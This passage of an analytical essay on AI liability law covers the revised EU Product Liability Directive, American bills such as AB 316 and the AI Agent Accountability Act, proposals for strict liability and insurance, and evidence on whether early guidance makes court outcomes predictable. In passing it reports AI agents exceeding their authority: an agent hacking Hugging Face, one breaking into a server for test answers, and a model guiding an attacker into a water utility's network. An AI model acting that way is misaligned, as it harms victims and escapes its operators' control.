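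The EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes software in its definition of a product, whether the software runs on the customer's device or on a remote server, so an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The 1985 directive it replaces covered movable goods and electricity. A component supplier can be liable alongside the firm that builds the finished product, and components can be intangible. In the English example of the scan-reading tool, the patient might be able to sue the application firm and the foundation-model developer directly, without waiting for them to argue over their contract.

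The directive also settles much of the argument about updates that split Japan's study group. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update and the cause was within its control. If the warehouse robot's stopping-distance bug had come from the manufacturer's own update, the injured worker would have a claim. A&O Shearman's worry that English firms might avoid a duty by withholding updates would matter much less under this rule, because withholding a necessary fix can itself lead to liability.

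When judges decide whether a product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, they must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A substantial change, through an update or learning, can also restart the ten-year limit on claims. The personal injury lawyers in England had asked about this.

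The scope is narrower than the phrase "strict liability for AI" suggests.

- Only people can claim, not companies, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI.
- It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Property that the owner uses only for work does not count, nor does data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not give rise to a claim by themselves.
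- Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product answers for the result.
- A manufacturer can still plead that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

The victims of the fraudulent agent would get nothing under the directive because they lost only money. The directive therefore closes most of the software gap but only part of the second gap.

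The directive's definition of a product also leaves some cases unclear. It covers software but not information, so the publisher of an e-book with a dangerous recipe is outside the directive. If a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose, a court will have to decide whether the software is defective or the information is wrong. The better reading is probably that the software is defective, because its purpose is to produce the advice.

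Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state misses that deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The national court must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it can, and the person may be able to claim compensation from the state. Even in countries that act on time, the new rules cover only products put on the market or into service after 9 December, so courts will go on applying the 1985 rules to older products for years.

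### The directive the EU dropped

The European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive on the same day in September 2022. It would have left national fault rules in place but made fault claims over AI easier to prove. It would have covered some losses that product liability leaves out, such as those of a job applicant rejected by a biased system.

In February 2025, the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement on the text. Several governments and industry groups thought the proposal unnecessary after the AI Act and the new product rules, and the Commission was by then under pressure to simplify its digital laws. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the withdrawal and argued that legal uncertainty would benefit large technology companies. The Commission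 left open whether it would propose something else.

As a result, Europe has legislated for injured workers but left rejected applicants mostly to national fault law, under which courts will again settle liability first.

### American measures, from a barred excuse to strict liability

In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) ask a question that many agent cases will raise, which is whether a developer, business or user can use a system's autonomy as a defense. California's legislature has answered it with AB 316, in force since January 2026, which bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

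TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes Bruce Schneier, who gives the best reason for such a rule. If "faulty AI" were an excuse, a company could escape liability for its mistakes by replacing its writers, lawyers or doctors with software.

AB 316 is narrower than it may appear. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. The claimant still has to prove every element of the claim. The developer of the fraudulent agent could defend itself by showing that it had been careful, without mentioning autonomy.

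Congress is considering several broader proposals, including the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The act would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. It would cover standalone software. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists design defects, missing warnings, broken promises and strict liability among the possible claims against developers. Business users would be liable for unauthorised changes or misuse, but could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and able to pay.

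Hawley's newer bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, covers hacking by AI agents, which existing federal law struggles to reach because that law requires intent. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, a witness described an AI model that had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and tried more than 2,800 logins. The bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and Murphy said executives might go to prison.

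After the attack on Hugging Face, few frontier developers could plausibly deny knowing that their agents can hack. Most of the dispute would be about which safeguards are "reasonable". The bill therefore removes the problem of intent but keeps a test of care, so a careful developer would still owe the victim nothing under it.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, goes further with the CLAIM Act, a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc's summary, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This is the most direct answer to Hawthorne's question among these measures.

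| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Can a careful developer still be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Adopted; applies to products marketed after 9 December | Yes, if the product was defective |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Only where other law already makes it so |
| AI LEAD Act | Bill in the Senate | Yes, for some product claims |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill in the Senate | No |
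| CLAIM Act | Draft in the House | Yes |

### Weil's reforms

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. The framework Weil presented in a February talk at Harvard (2026) also had three parts.

The first part is strict liability, for the reasons the fraudulent agent illustrates. The second is compulsory liability insurance, with higher requirements for models that have more dangerous capabilities. Insurance would ensure that somebody can pay, and it would put a price on risk before an accident, because insurers would charge more to cover models they expect to generate more claims.

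The third part is punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets and insurance, so the threat of ordinary damages does little to prevent one. Courts could add punitive damages in smaller cases that arise from the same danger. If an agent broke into a company's server and took only test answers, but might as easily have shut down a hospital, the award would reflect the larger risk. American courts mostly reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, limits that Weil has complained about since at least 2024. The fight over the $200 million in *Benavides* suggests that companies would strongly resist a wider use.

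A judge could adopt strict liability and perhaps expand punitive damages, but no judge can order a whole industry to buy insurance. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares ordinary tort liability with immunity for firms that adopt safeguards and with no-fault compensation, in which victims can receive payment without proving that anyone was careless. Immunity and no-fault compensation would also need a statute in practice. The need for legislation is the third camp's strongest argument, because it does not depend on a guess about how bold judges will be.

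*Insuring emerging risks* (2025), however, recommends strict liability for only a subset of AI harms, with lighter rules for technologies that prove safer, perhaps including future self-driving cars. Broader strict liability would also be hard to justify to people injured by careful human drivers, because they would get nothing while the victims of careful machines collected damages.

### Slow, early, lobbied and costly

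Legislation is slow. The revised directive will cover its first products more than four years after the Commission proposed it. The guidance in Japan and the legal statement in England each took less than half as long. In Washington, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026 (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party over new rules. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

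Legislators who do act quickly may act too early. The EU set detailed duties for high-risk AI in its AI Act, then had to postpone many of them to December 2027 and August 2028. Clyde & Co report that the stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies to apply them were not ready. The software gap also began as a legislative choice, because lawmakers in the 1980s and 1990s defined products in a way that was sensible then but is now outdated.

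Companies also lobby legislators, and a statute can remove claims as well as create them, so some legislatures that go first will probably choose less liability. In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models. Technology firms praised it and consumer groups criticised it, according to Insurance Journal. Senator Cynthia Lummis earlier proposed immunity from some lawsuits for developers whose products licensed professionals use, on condition that the developers publish key design information (PYMNTS, a business news site). That trade may be reasonable, but a patient whose doctor uses the product would lose a claim without having a say. The ten-year ban on state rules that Frazier preferred would also have been a statute.

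The last objection is that strict liability would deter small firms, which can't spread the cost of a large claim over many customers. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues more broadly that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Ball, though skeptical of lawsuits, asked in Hyperdimensional whether users, including small businesses with little technical knowledge, should bear all these risks. A small firm that buys an AI agent is in that position, so weaker liability for developers does not obviously help small business as a whole.

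Legislators can also base liability rules on a company's size. The Future of Life Institute's model bill applies only to frontier developers. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer that uses a small software firm's component can agree not to reclaim damages from that firm. The injured person can still sue either company.

### Statutes that leave room

A statute can set an open-ended standard, though the objection about early rules assumes it has to be detailed. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would give developers and business users a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. The Hawley-Murphy bill's "reasonable safeguards" and the EU directive's test of the safety people are "entitled to expect" are also open-ended standards. None of these would go out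 of date when the next model is released.

The drawback is that none of these laws specifies what a company should do in practice. Either a court will decide after an accident which safeguards were reasonable in 2026, or a ministry will decide beforehand. Japan's Product Liability Act already works this way, as METI's analysis of the warehouse robot illustrates.

Who should go first therefore depends on the question. A legislature can settle in a sentence whether software is a product, whether a careful developer must still pay, and who must carry insurance. In Japan and England, nobody else can easily settle whether software is a product. A statute is poorly suited to deciding how carefully a particular agent should have been tested. If the law sets an open-ended standard, that question goes to the people whose answers the third camp thought insufficient, but they would then be interpreting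 a law that gives the victim a claim.

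## Does speaking first make outcomes more predictable?

METI and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce both issued guidance early because firms were unsure of the law. Liability could become more predictable in several ways. Managers may feel surer about what their company would owe after an accident. Forecasts in the guidance may match what judges decide. Judgments may also grow more alike as they accumulate, with or without guidance, until lawyers can predict the next one from earlier ones.

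Guidance can make a company more confident in its prediction while making that prediction worse. The company in METI's example that sold a course on a false promise of a subsidy might read the guidance, conclude that its notice to customers protects it, and then lose in court. A forecast that "it depends on the facts" can never be wrong, but it does not help anyone decide whether to buy a system.

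Nobody appears to have measured any of this for the 2026 texts. METI's guidance is eight months old and the final English statement is five months old, so few disputes that began after either could have reached judgment. The nearest evidence comes from older guidance on other subjects, a study of American construction disputes, and research on how managers react to legal information.

### Cryptoassets: a forecast that a judge adopted within weeks

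The English taskforce published its first legal statement on 18 November 2019, after a public consultation. Bartlam, McKee and colleagues (2019) note that Vos, who wrote its foreword, acknowledged that it was not binding. The statement concluded, among other things, that English law should treat Bitcoin and other cryptoassets as property. This had been seriously in doubt because English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. "Things in possession" are objects that somebody can hold, such as a car, and "things in action" are rights that somebody can enforce by suing, such as a debt. A bitcoin is neither, because nobody can pick it up and nobody owes it.

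The question reached a judge 25 days later. After ransomware hit a Canadian company, its English insurer paid the attackers in Bitcoin, then asked the High Court for a proprietary injunction, an order that stops people from moving a particular asset while the court works out who owns it. Such an order makes sense only if the asset is property, so the judge had to decide whether Bitcoin is property. In *AA v Persons Unknown*, on 13 December 2019, Mr Justice Bryan adopted the taskforce's analysis and held that cryptoassets are property, according to SCL's *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020).

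This is the clearest success for guidance that came before case law, but the judgment was not a demanding test. INSOL Europe's *Digital Assets Case Summaries* describes an interim application that the insurer made without notice, so nobody argued that Bitcoin was not property. For the same reason, CMS's *English High Court rules in cyber insurance case that cryptoassets are property* warns against treating the decision like one that follows a full trial. The panel also had an earlier case to draw on, because the High Court had already dealt with stolen cryptoassets in *Robertson v Persons Unknown*. Quest and Jones, in *Legal Statement on Cryptoassets and Smart Contracts receives first judicial approval*, call *AA* the first decision to refer to the statement, but they are not neutral, because Quest helped write it.

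Later events supported the forecast. In *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), the High Court reached the same conclusion about a different cryptoasset after a trial. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law on 2 December 2025, provides that a thing can be property even if it fits neither traditional category. The Law Commission had recommended this, and Parliament closely based the Act on the Commission's July 2024 draft bill. Hogan Lovells' *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 comes into force* describes the Act as confirming the existing common law position.

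People who want legislation first could point out that, six years after the statement, the Law Commission and Parliament still thought a statute was worth having. High Court judges had agreed with the panel's forecast, but a higher court could have overruled them, so enough doubt remained for a statute to be useful.

The forecast may also have come true partly because the taskforce made it. The judge had the panel's reasoning available, and a very senior judge had backed it. This hardly matters to a firm that wants to know its legal position, since a forecast that judges find persuasive is a useful one. But it makes *AA* weaker evidence that the panel can read existing law accurately, because the judgment was not independent of the forecast.

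The cryptoasset record's implications for AI are less clear. Whether Bitcoin is property is a yes-or-no question, and the answer does not depend on how anyone behaved. Some questions in the 2026 statement are similar, such as whether vicarious liability extends to AI systems and whether standalone software is a product under the 1987 Act. Once a senior court agrees with the panel on those, everyone can rely on the answer. But most AI claims will depend on whether a particular hospital or developer took reasonable care. A judge could adopt all of the panel's reasoning on this and still reach a result that neither side expected.

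### Japan's earlier guidance is harder to score

Japan has used ministry guidance of this kind for longer than England has used legal statements. METI first published interpretive guidelines on electronic commerce in 2002, covering matters such as when an online order becomes a contract. As with the AI guidance, the ministry was interpreting general civil law in a field with few judgments. It has since revised the guidelines many times to reflect new judgments and statutes.

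The revisions keep the guidelines useful to firms but make it hard to tell how well METI predicted the courts. Where the current edition agrees with the case law, METI may have revised it to match. A fair check would compare what the early editions said on points no court had yet ruled on with what courts later decided. Nobody appears to have published one. The guidelines have lasted more than twenty years, which suggests that firms find them worth consulting, but firms' confidence in them doesn't show that they are accurate.

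The second Japanese example is a paper on AI and copyright that an expert panel under the Agency for Cultural Affairs published in March 2024. Japanese law lets developers copy protected works for purposes such as data analysis, as long as the aim is not to enjoy the expression in them. In the panel's view, this permission has limits and does not cover, for example, copying articles so that a system can reproduce their expression in its answers. In August 2025, the Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi newspapers sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, over its use of their articles.

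A judgment on that point would directly test the panel's reading, but the lawsuits alone do not. The paper did not prevent the dispute, but that is not a failure, because newspapers can also use guidance on what developers may copy to judge whether they have a claim worth bringing. METI's liability guidance could have the same effect, so a rise in AI lawsuits in Japan over the next few years would not show that the guidance had made the law less predictable.

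### Whether case law settles down by itself

Supporters of the courts can accept that early guidance is sometimes right but still call it unnecessary because they expect judgments to converge anyway. Economists and lawyers have long theorized that judgments converge because people keep challenging rules that produce bad results until judges replace them, while good rules go unchallenged.

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, tested this on a single rule. They collected all 461 decisions they could find in which American state appeal courts had considered the "economic loss rule" in construction disputes between 1970 and 2005. The rule prevents people from suing in tort for a purely financial loss. If a builder installs windows badly, the owner has to rely on a contract to recover the cost of refitting them, but can sue in tort if rain comes through and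 ruins the furniture.

They read each decision and recorded whether the court applied the rule or made an exception. Most states recognise certain exceptions, such as fraud. The study calls other exceptions "idiosyncratic" because only a few states recognise them and courts elsewhere have rejected them. If the law was converging on the rule without exceptions, all exceptions should have become rarer over time. If it was converging on the rule with its usual exceptions, only the idiosyncratic ones should have become rarer.

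Neither happened. Courts made exceptions in 171 of the 461 cases, and 57 of those exceptions were idiosyncratic. Exceptions overall became less common until the early 1990s, and the idiosyncratic ones fell to about 10% of cases by the middle of that decade. Both then increased again. Niblett and colleagues say that if they had written the paper ten years earlier, they would have concluded that the law had converged.

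Similar cases therefore had different results in neighbouring states. Courts in Colorado have consistently held that builders owe property owners a duty in tort, while courts in Utah have rejected such a duty. Virginia does not impose one, but West Virginia and Maryland do. In 1999 Florida's Supreme Court went against earlier decisions in the state and held that home buyers could sue an engineer who had failed to notice structural defects. Judges also disagreed more when they made an unusual exception, with at least one dissenting in 19% of those cases, compared with 9% of the cases with a widely recognised exception.

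The sample omits many construction cases from the 1970s and 1980s because they did not mention the economic loss rule by name. Owners probably won more often in those cases, so exceptions were probably more common in the early years than the figures show. Including the missing cases would make the early fall steeper, but it would not remove the later rise. The theory would still not fit the data.

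The economic loss rule also matters for AI because it affects whether someone can sue in tort when a system causes only financial loss, as a chatbot's wrong answer usually does. Construction should have been an easy subject for courts, since the industry is similar across the country and its technology changed little over the period. Courts dealing with AI will have to agree on rules while the systems keep changing.

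This finding may not hold for other rules, because Niblett and colleagues chose one on a disputed border between contract and tort, and they expect courts to agree sooner on less controversial rules. The law can also be predictable within each state even when states disagree. A builder in Colorado could have predicted the answer quite well. A company that sells the same AI system in all fifty states has a harder problem because it has to deal with every state's answer. England and Japan each have one supreme court that can settle disagreements between lower courts, although the Florida reversal shows that a single court can also change the answer.

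One of the study's findings supports the case for guidance. Federal precedent influenced state courts even though it did not bind them, and the English taskforce hopes its legal statements will have roughly the same effect. The influence was limited, though, because the states had diverged again by 2005.

### What managers plan when somebody reminds them of the law

METI and the taskforce also claim that uncertainty holds firms back. The only randomised evidence close to this question is an online experiment that Lee, Larsen and colleagues ran in August 2019 and reported in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?* (2019). They analysed the answers of 1,245 American managers at health care, transport or retail businesses with at least 50 employees, each randomly assigned to one of five groups.

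Everyone first read a paragraph saying that early adopters of AI were starting to benefit. The control group then read that managers would need to think about issues such as transparency, bias, safety and privacy. The other four groups read about a law or regulator instead. Everyone then answered questions about their plans, including how many of their firm's business processes, from none to ten or more, would use AI in the following year. The average answer was 3.4.

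| What the group read about | Change in planned AI processes, compared with the control group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed federal law on algorithms in general | −0.55 | 0.26 |
| The federal regulator for their own industry | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| Existing law, including tort, labour and civil rights law | −0.62 | 0.25 |
| California's data privacy law | −0.44 | 0.20 |

The most relevant figures here are for the managers who read about existing law. They read that firms using AI were already subject to some legal requirements, and that tort law, for example, may require a company to avoid careless uses of AI that could harm the public. These managers planned to use AI in 0.62 fewer processes, about 18% below the average. The standard error was 0.25, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1 processes.

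Lee and colleagues think managers are uncertain how existing law applies to AI and become more cautious when reminded of possible lawsuits. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, the researchers' own summary, adds that stressing existing law can increase managers' uncertainty. The experiment cannot establish this, because it measured managers' plans, not their uncertainty. A manager who already understood that carelessness leads to liability, but had not been thinking about it, might also have cut back after the reminder.

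The fall counts against METI's argument under either reading. METI's guidance in effect reminds managers, at great length, that tort law applies to AI. If managers cut back because they had forgotten about liability, the guidance may make them more cautious too, at least at first. If they cut back because they did not know what the law required, a clear explanation might reverse the effect. No group in the experiment read such an explanation, so nobody knows which reading is right.

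Lee and colleagues also suggest that clearer or more specific rules would deter managers less, because the group that read about its own industry's regulator cut back by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant. This evidence is weak, because the difference between that group and the one that read about existing law is about 0.24 processes, roughly the standard error on either figure, and could easily be chance.

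Greater caution can be beneficial. Managers in all four groups attached more importance to AI safety than the control group did, and the group that read about existing law planned to spend a larger share of its AI budget on strategy and a smaller share on things such as staff training. No group's total budget changed significantly. In larger firms, the reminder about existing law also led managers to plan to hire more managers. These responses are close to what tort law is supposed to achieve, although planning to hire more managers does not in itself make a product safer.

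The published version, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), concentrates on ethical concerns and plans to adopt AI. In both versions, the managers filled out a questionnaire that took a few minutes and did not commit their firms to anything. They also answered before generative AI became a common office tool, so the size of the effect is probably out of date.

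### How many firms say liability is a barrier

The European Commission asked about liability more directly in a telephone survey of 9,640 firms in 30 countries, which Ipsos and a Brussels research centre carried out between January and March 2020. Only 7% of the firms they contacted took part (European Commission, 2020). The interviewers introduced the survey as one about technology in general, because firms in a pilot were reluctant to answer questions about AI. This probably reduced the bias towards firms that already used AI.

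In the 27 EU countries, 59% of firms thought liability for damage caused by AI was relevant to them, and 33% of those called it a major obstacle to using AI, which is about one in five of all firms. Among firms that planned to start using AI within two years, 64% thought liability was relevant and 43% of those called it a major obstacle, which is a little over a quarter of the firms planning to use AI.

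People often quote the 43% figure without mentioning the smaller group it refers to. The Commission relied on the figure when it proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022.

Kazakova, Dunne and colleagues (2020) found in *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence* that liability was one of the bigger external obstacles to adopting AI, about level with strict rules on data and slightly behind a lack of funding. Obstacles inside the firm mattered more. Among firms that thought each obstacle relevant, 57% had major difficulty hiring people with the right skills and 52% named the cost of adoption. The researchers doubt that legal barriers are what make AI projects fail.

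The survey's figures also combine firms that are unsure of the liability rules with firms that understand the rules but dislike them, because legal uncertainty was not one of the eight external obstacles in the questionnaire. When the researchers planned the survey, they treated legal uncertainty and discomfort with liability as different concerns, and they suggested that uncertainty might lead firms to wait and see.

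Together, the experiment and the survey support the claim that liability affects decisions about AI. They do not show that explaining the law to firms would increase adoption, which is the claim METI and the taskforce need. Skills and cost would still hold many firms back, so even guidance that fully clarified the law could have little effect on adoption.

### Why firms follow documents that do not bind them

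If firms follow guidance, it can make their behaviour more predictable even if it does not predict judgments. For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), the Yale law professor Parrillo interviewed 135 people in government, industry and non-governmental organisations across eight fields of regulation to find out why American firms follow guidance. Agencies are supposed to treat guidance as a suggestion and consider other approaches, but firms often face what Parrillo calls "overwhelming pressure" to follow it.

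Firms feel strong pressure to follow guidance when they need an agency's approval before they can act, when they deal with the same officials repeatedly and want to stay on good terms, and when people inside the firm favour following it. They also consider the consequences of enforcement, including the cost of fighting a case they might win. Where these incentives are weak, as in much of the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work, firms feel less need to comply.

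Most of these incentives are missing for the AI texts. METI does not license AI systems under tort law and cannot punish a company for carelessness, and the English taskforce has no powers over companies at all. The incentive most likely to remain is inside the firm, where lawyers and compliance staff can use the guidance to persuade colleagues. Firms may also worry that a court will hold a departure from the guidance against them, but this is a weaker threat than a regulator refusing to approve a drug. Japanese firms may pay more attention than Parrillo's account suggests, since METI deals with many of them on other matters.

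Parrillo also found that agencies often become rigid about their guidance because firms and others press them to be consistent. Rubin (2022), reviewing the study in *Uncovering the Hidden World of Administrative Guidance*, reports that firms want clarity most. One of Parrillo's interviewees wanted an agency to say "what I can do and what I can't do" and would design a business around the answer. An American agency can meet that request because the officials who write the guidance usually help decide how the agency applies it. METI can only tell a firm how it thinks a judge ought to rule.

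The interviewees knew the system well. Agency contacts and members of the body that sponsored the research helped to find them, so small firms that have never read any guidance were probably missing. The interviews explain why firms comply, but not how many do or whether compliance leads to fewer or more predictable lawsuits.

### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate liability correctly, so their behaviour might reveal what they think of the law. If guidance makes liability more predictable, AI insurance should become easier to buy in Japan and England than in the United States.

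In the United States, insurance cover for AI is narrowing. Insurers used to say little about AI, so firms had to hope that their ordinary policies would cover it. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers now sometimes include AI expressly but more often exclude it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which normally pay when a business injures a third party or damages their property.

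Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, was seeing more insurers file with state regulators to use three of the standard exclusions. She called this "a major shift" in how the industry treats AI risks.

Insurers are also starting to sell separate AI cover. In 2025, for example, the insurance firm Armilla began selling policies through the Lloyd's of London market for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. A firm that loses AI cover under its general policy may therefore be able to buy it separately, at a price that reflects the risk. If so, insurers are using the exclusions to price AI separately rather than refusing to insure it.

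The exclusions are weak evidence about legal predictability. They took effect three months before METI published its guidance and six months before the final English statement, so insurers cannot have been reacting to either text. Insurers may also fear risks that explaining the law would not remove, such as the mass claims that one faulty model could cause. There appear to be no data comparing AI exclusions, prices or new policies in the United States, England and Japan, and a comparison would be difficult because insurers in other countries also use the American wording.

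The exclusions may also cause disputes. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association for insurance agents, quotes the definition of generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". This clearly covers a chatbot, but it is less clear whether an AI route planner creates a "response" when it suggests a road. If a haulage company's lorry leaves that road, the company might have to go to court over whether it is liable and again over whether it is insured.

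### What would settle it

On present evidence, speaking first can make a yes-or-no question of law more predictable if judges respect the people who speak. The cryptoasset statement did this, and the English panel's views on vicarious liability and software could do the same. There is no comparable evidence that anyone can forecast how courts will judge reasonable care, which is the subject of most of METI's guidance. Waiting for judgments to converge is also less dependable than its supporters suppose, at least in a country with fifty sets of state courts. This favours speaking first, but only slightly, because the evidence against waiting comes from one rule in one industry.

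Researchers could test the accuracy of both texts by checking the definite positions taken by METI and the taskforce against later judgments. They would also need predictions on the same points from experienced litigators who had not read the texts. If the taskforce were right 80% of the time, its record would be impressive compared with 60% for other lawyers, but much less so compared with 75%. Even with the larger gap, researchers would need roughly 80 judgments to be reasonably sure that the difference was not luck. Neither country is likely to have that many soon, because many cases settle and the others take years.

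Mock cases would give an answer sooner. Researchers could send the file on the course subsidy dispute to a few hundred serving or retired Japanese judges and include METI's guidance for half of them. Suppose that 55% of the judges without the guidance found the company liable, compared with 85% of those who had it. A company could plan around 85%, and its lawyer could advise it to settle. If both groups found the company liable at the same rate, the guidance would not have made court outcomes more predictable, even if it reassured firms. Repeating the experiment with other disputes could show whether guidance affects only questions such as whether software is a product, or also whether a company took reasonable care.

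To test the effect on firms, researchers should repeat the American experiment and add the group it lacked. One group of managers would read only that tort law applies to AI, while the added group would also read a clear account of what the law requires. If uncertainty is holding firms back, the second group should plan to use more AI than the first. Researchers should then check what both groups had bought a year later. They should also ask insurers in Tokyo, London and New York to quote for the same AI system, because people are less likely to give a price casually than a survey answer.

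## Which route keeps up with more capable systems?

An accurate forecast of the law can still go out of date. If METI correctly predicts how a Japanese judge would treat the AI of April 2026, the prediction may be of little help to a firm that buys a much more capable system in 2028. Legal theory gives some support to leaving AI to the courts for this reason, since they decide each case when it arrives, but less support than it seems at first.

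### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a court settles afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a safe speed is a standard. His encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) gives an example from pollution law. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would ban the release of "hazardous" substances and leave the courts to decide which ones those are.

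Negligence law can adapt to more capable systems without being amended, because courts compare a defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person or organization would do at the time. If a hospital relied entirely on scan-reading software before anyone had tested such software properly, a court would probably call that careless. Ten years later, if the software beat most radiologists, a court might call a hospital careless for refusing to use it.

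Guidance makes negligence more like a rule. Kaplow treats the difference between rules and standards as one of degree, which depends on how much people can learn in advance, not on the official label. If everyone knows that a court is likely to rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances, the study works almost like a rule. METI's guidance is non-binding, but it would have much the same effect if judges regularly used its four questions to classify AI.

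A simple prediction is that fast-changing technology makes rules obsolete but not standards. If a ministry spends ¥100 million on guidance that saves 1,000 firms ¥100,000 each in legal fees every year, the guidance pays for itself in a year. If new systems make it obsolete after six months, the savings cover only half its cost, and firms that keep following it may take the wrong precautions.

This leaves out revision. If the ministry can update the text for ¥20 million a year, it can maintain the savings of ¥100 million a year indefinitely. Kaplow points out that lawmakers can change a rule when they learn more. Expected changes make a rule less useful, but not useless. They also make a standard harder to predict, because a firm has to guess what a judge will think reasonable several years from now. Kaplow adds that tax and environmental law, which consist largely of detailed rules, do not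 change more slowly than the way courts apply negligence.

Kaplow is also sceptical about waiting for precedents. A precedent turns part of a standard into a rule that a ministry could have written at the start, and until the courts set it, everyone goes without the answer. Waiting can bring better information, but a lawsuit supplies the facts of only one dispute, and Kaplow thinks commissioning a study may be more efficient. That argument is weaker for AI than for water pollution, because waiting is more useful when the missing information does not exist yet. A study can test chemicals that factories already use, but METI's group could not study accidents involving agents that nobody had yet built.

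Rules are also most useful where the same situation keeps recurring, because lawmakers have to write them only once. Thousands of companies use chatbots to answer customers in much the same way, so a rule telling them in advance what care to take is worth writing. An agent that finds an unexpected way to finish its task may create a situation that never recurs. On Kaplow's reasoning, a ministry should therefore write specific rules for familiar uses of AI and leave unusual ones to a general standard.

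### What METI left open

METI called its guidance Version 1.0 and based it on the technology and law of the time. It warns that its discussions "may no longer be valid" once those change. METI may revise them "if necessary", but it set no timetable or trigger for doing so. A firm that uses the guidance in 2028 will have to judge for itself whether METI's assumptions still hold.

METI's view that most AI is currently assistive describes the market of early 2026 and will probably be the first part of its guidance to become outdated. The test behind that view should last longer because it compares an AI system with a reasonable person doing the same job, so a system can pass as it improves without any change to the guidance. However, METI also requires the supplier to offer the system as a substitute for human judgment. A supplier that keeps calling its product an aid can leave its customers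 with the duty to check every output long after the product outperforms them. It has a reason to do so, since developers of substitutive AI owe more care.

METI was much less definite about agents. It said that setting out each party's liability case by case was "difficult" because international discussion of how to assess and control agents' risks was still moving quickly, and the methods depended heavily on the technology and its use. It therefore offered the course subsidy dispute only to illustrate its general approach. For precautions, it pointed to future versions of the AI Guidelines for Business.

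The liability guidance can stay as it is while officials update the list of precautions in the guidelines, which is a sensible way to deal with a changing subject. The guidelines reached Version 1.2 within two years of their first publication. The communications ministry opened the next review on 30 October 2026 and plans a new version for March 2027, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The ministry proposed reorganising the measures for agents and robots into separate lists for developers, providers and users. These measures include giving an agent as few permissions as possible and stopping it when something goes wrong. If the ministry adopts them, a company that lets its support agent search the whole internet for facts that are in the company's own records will find its conduct harder to defend.

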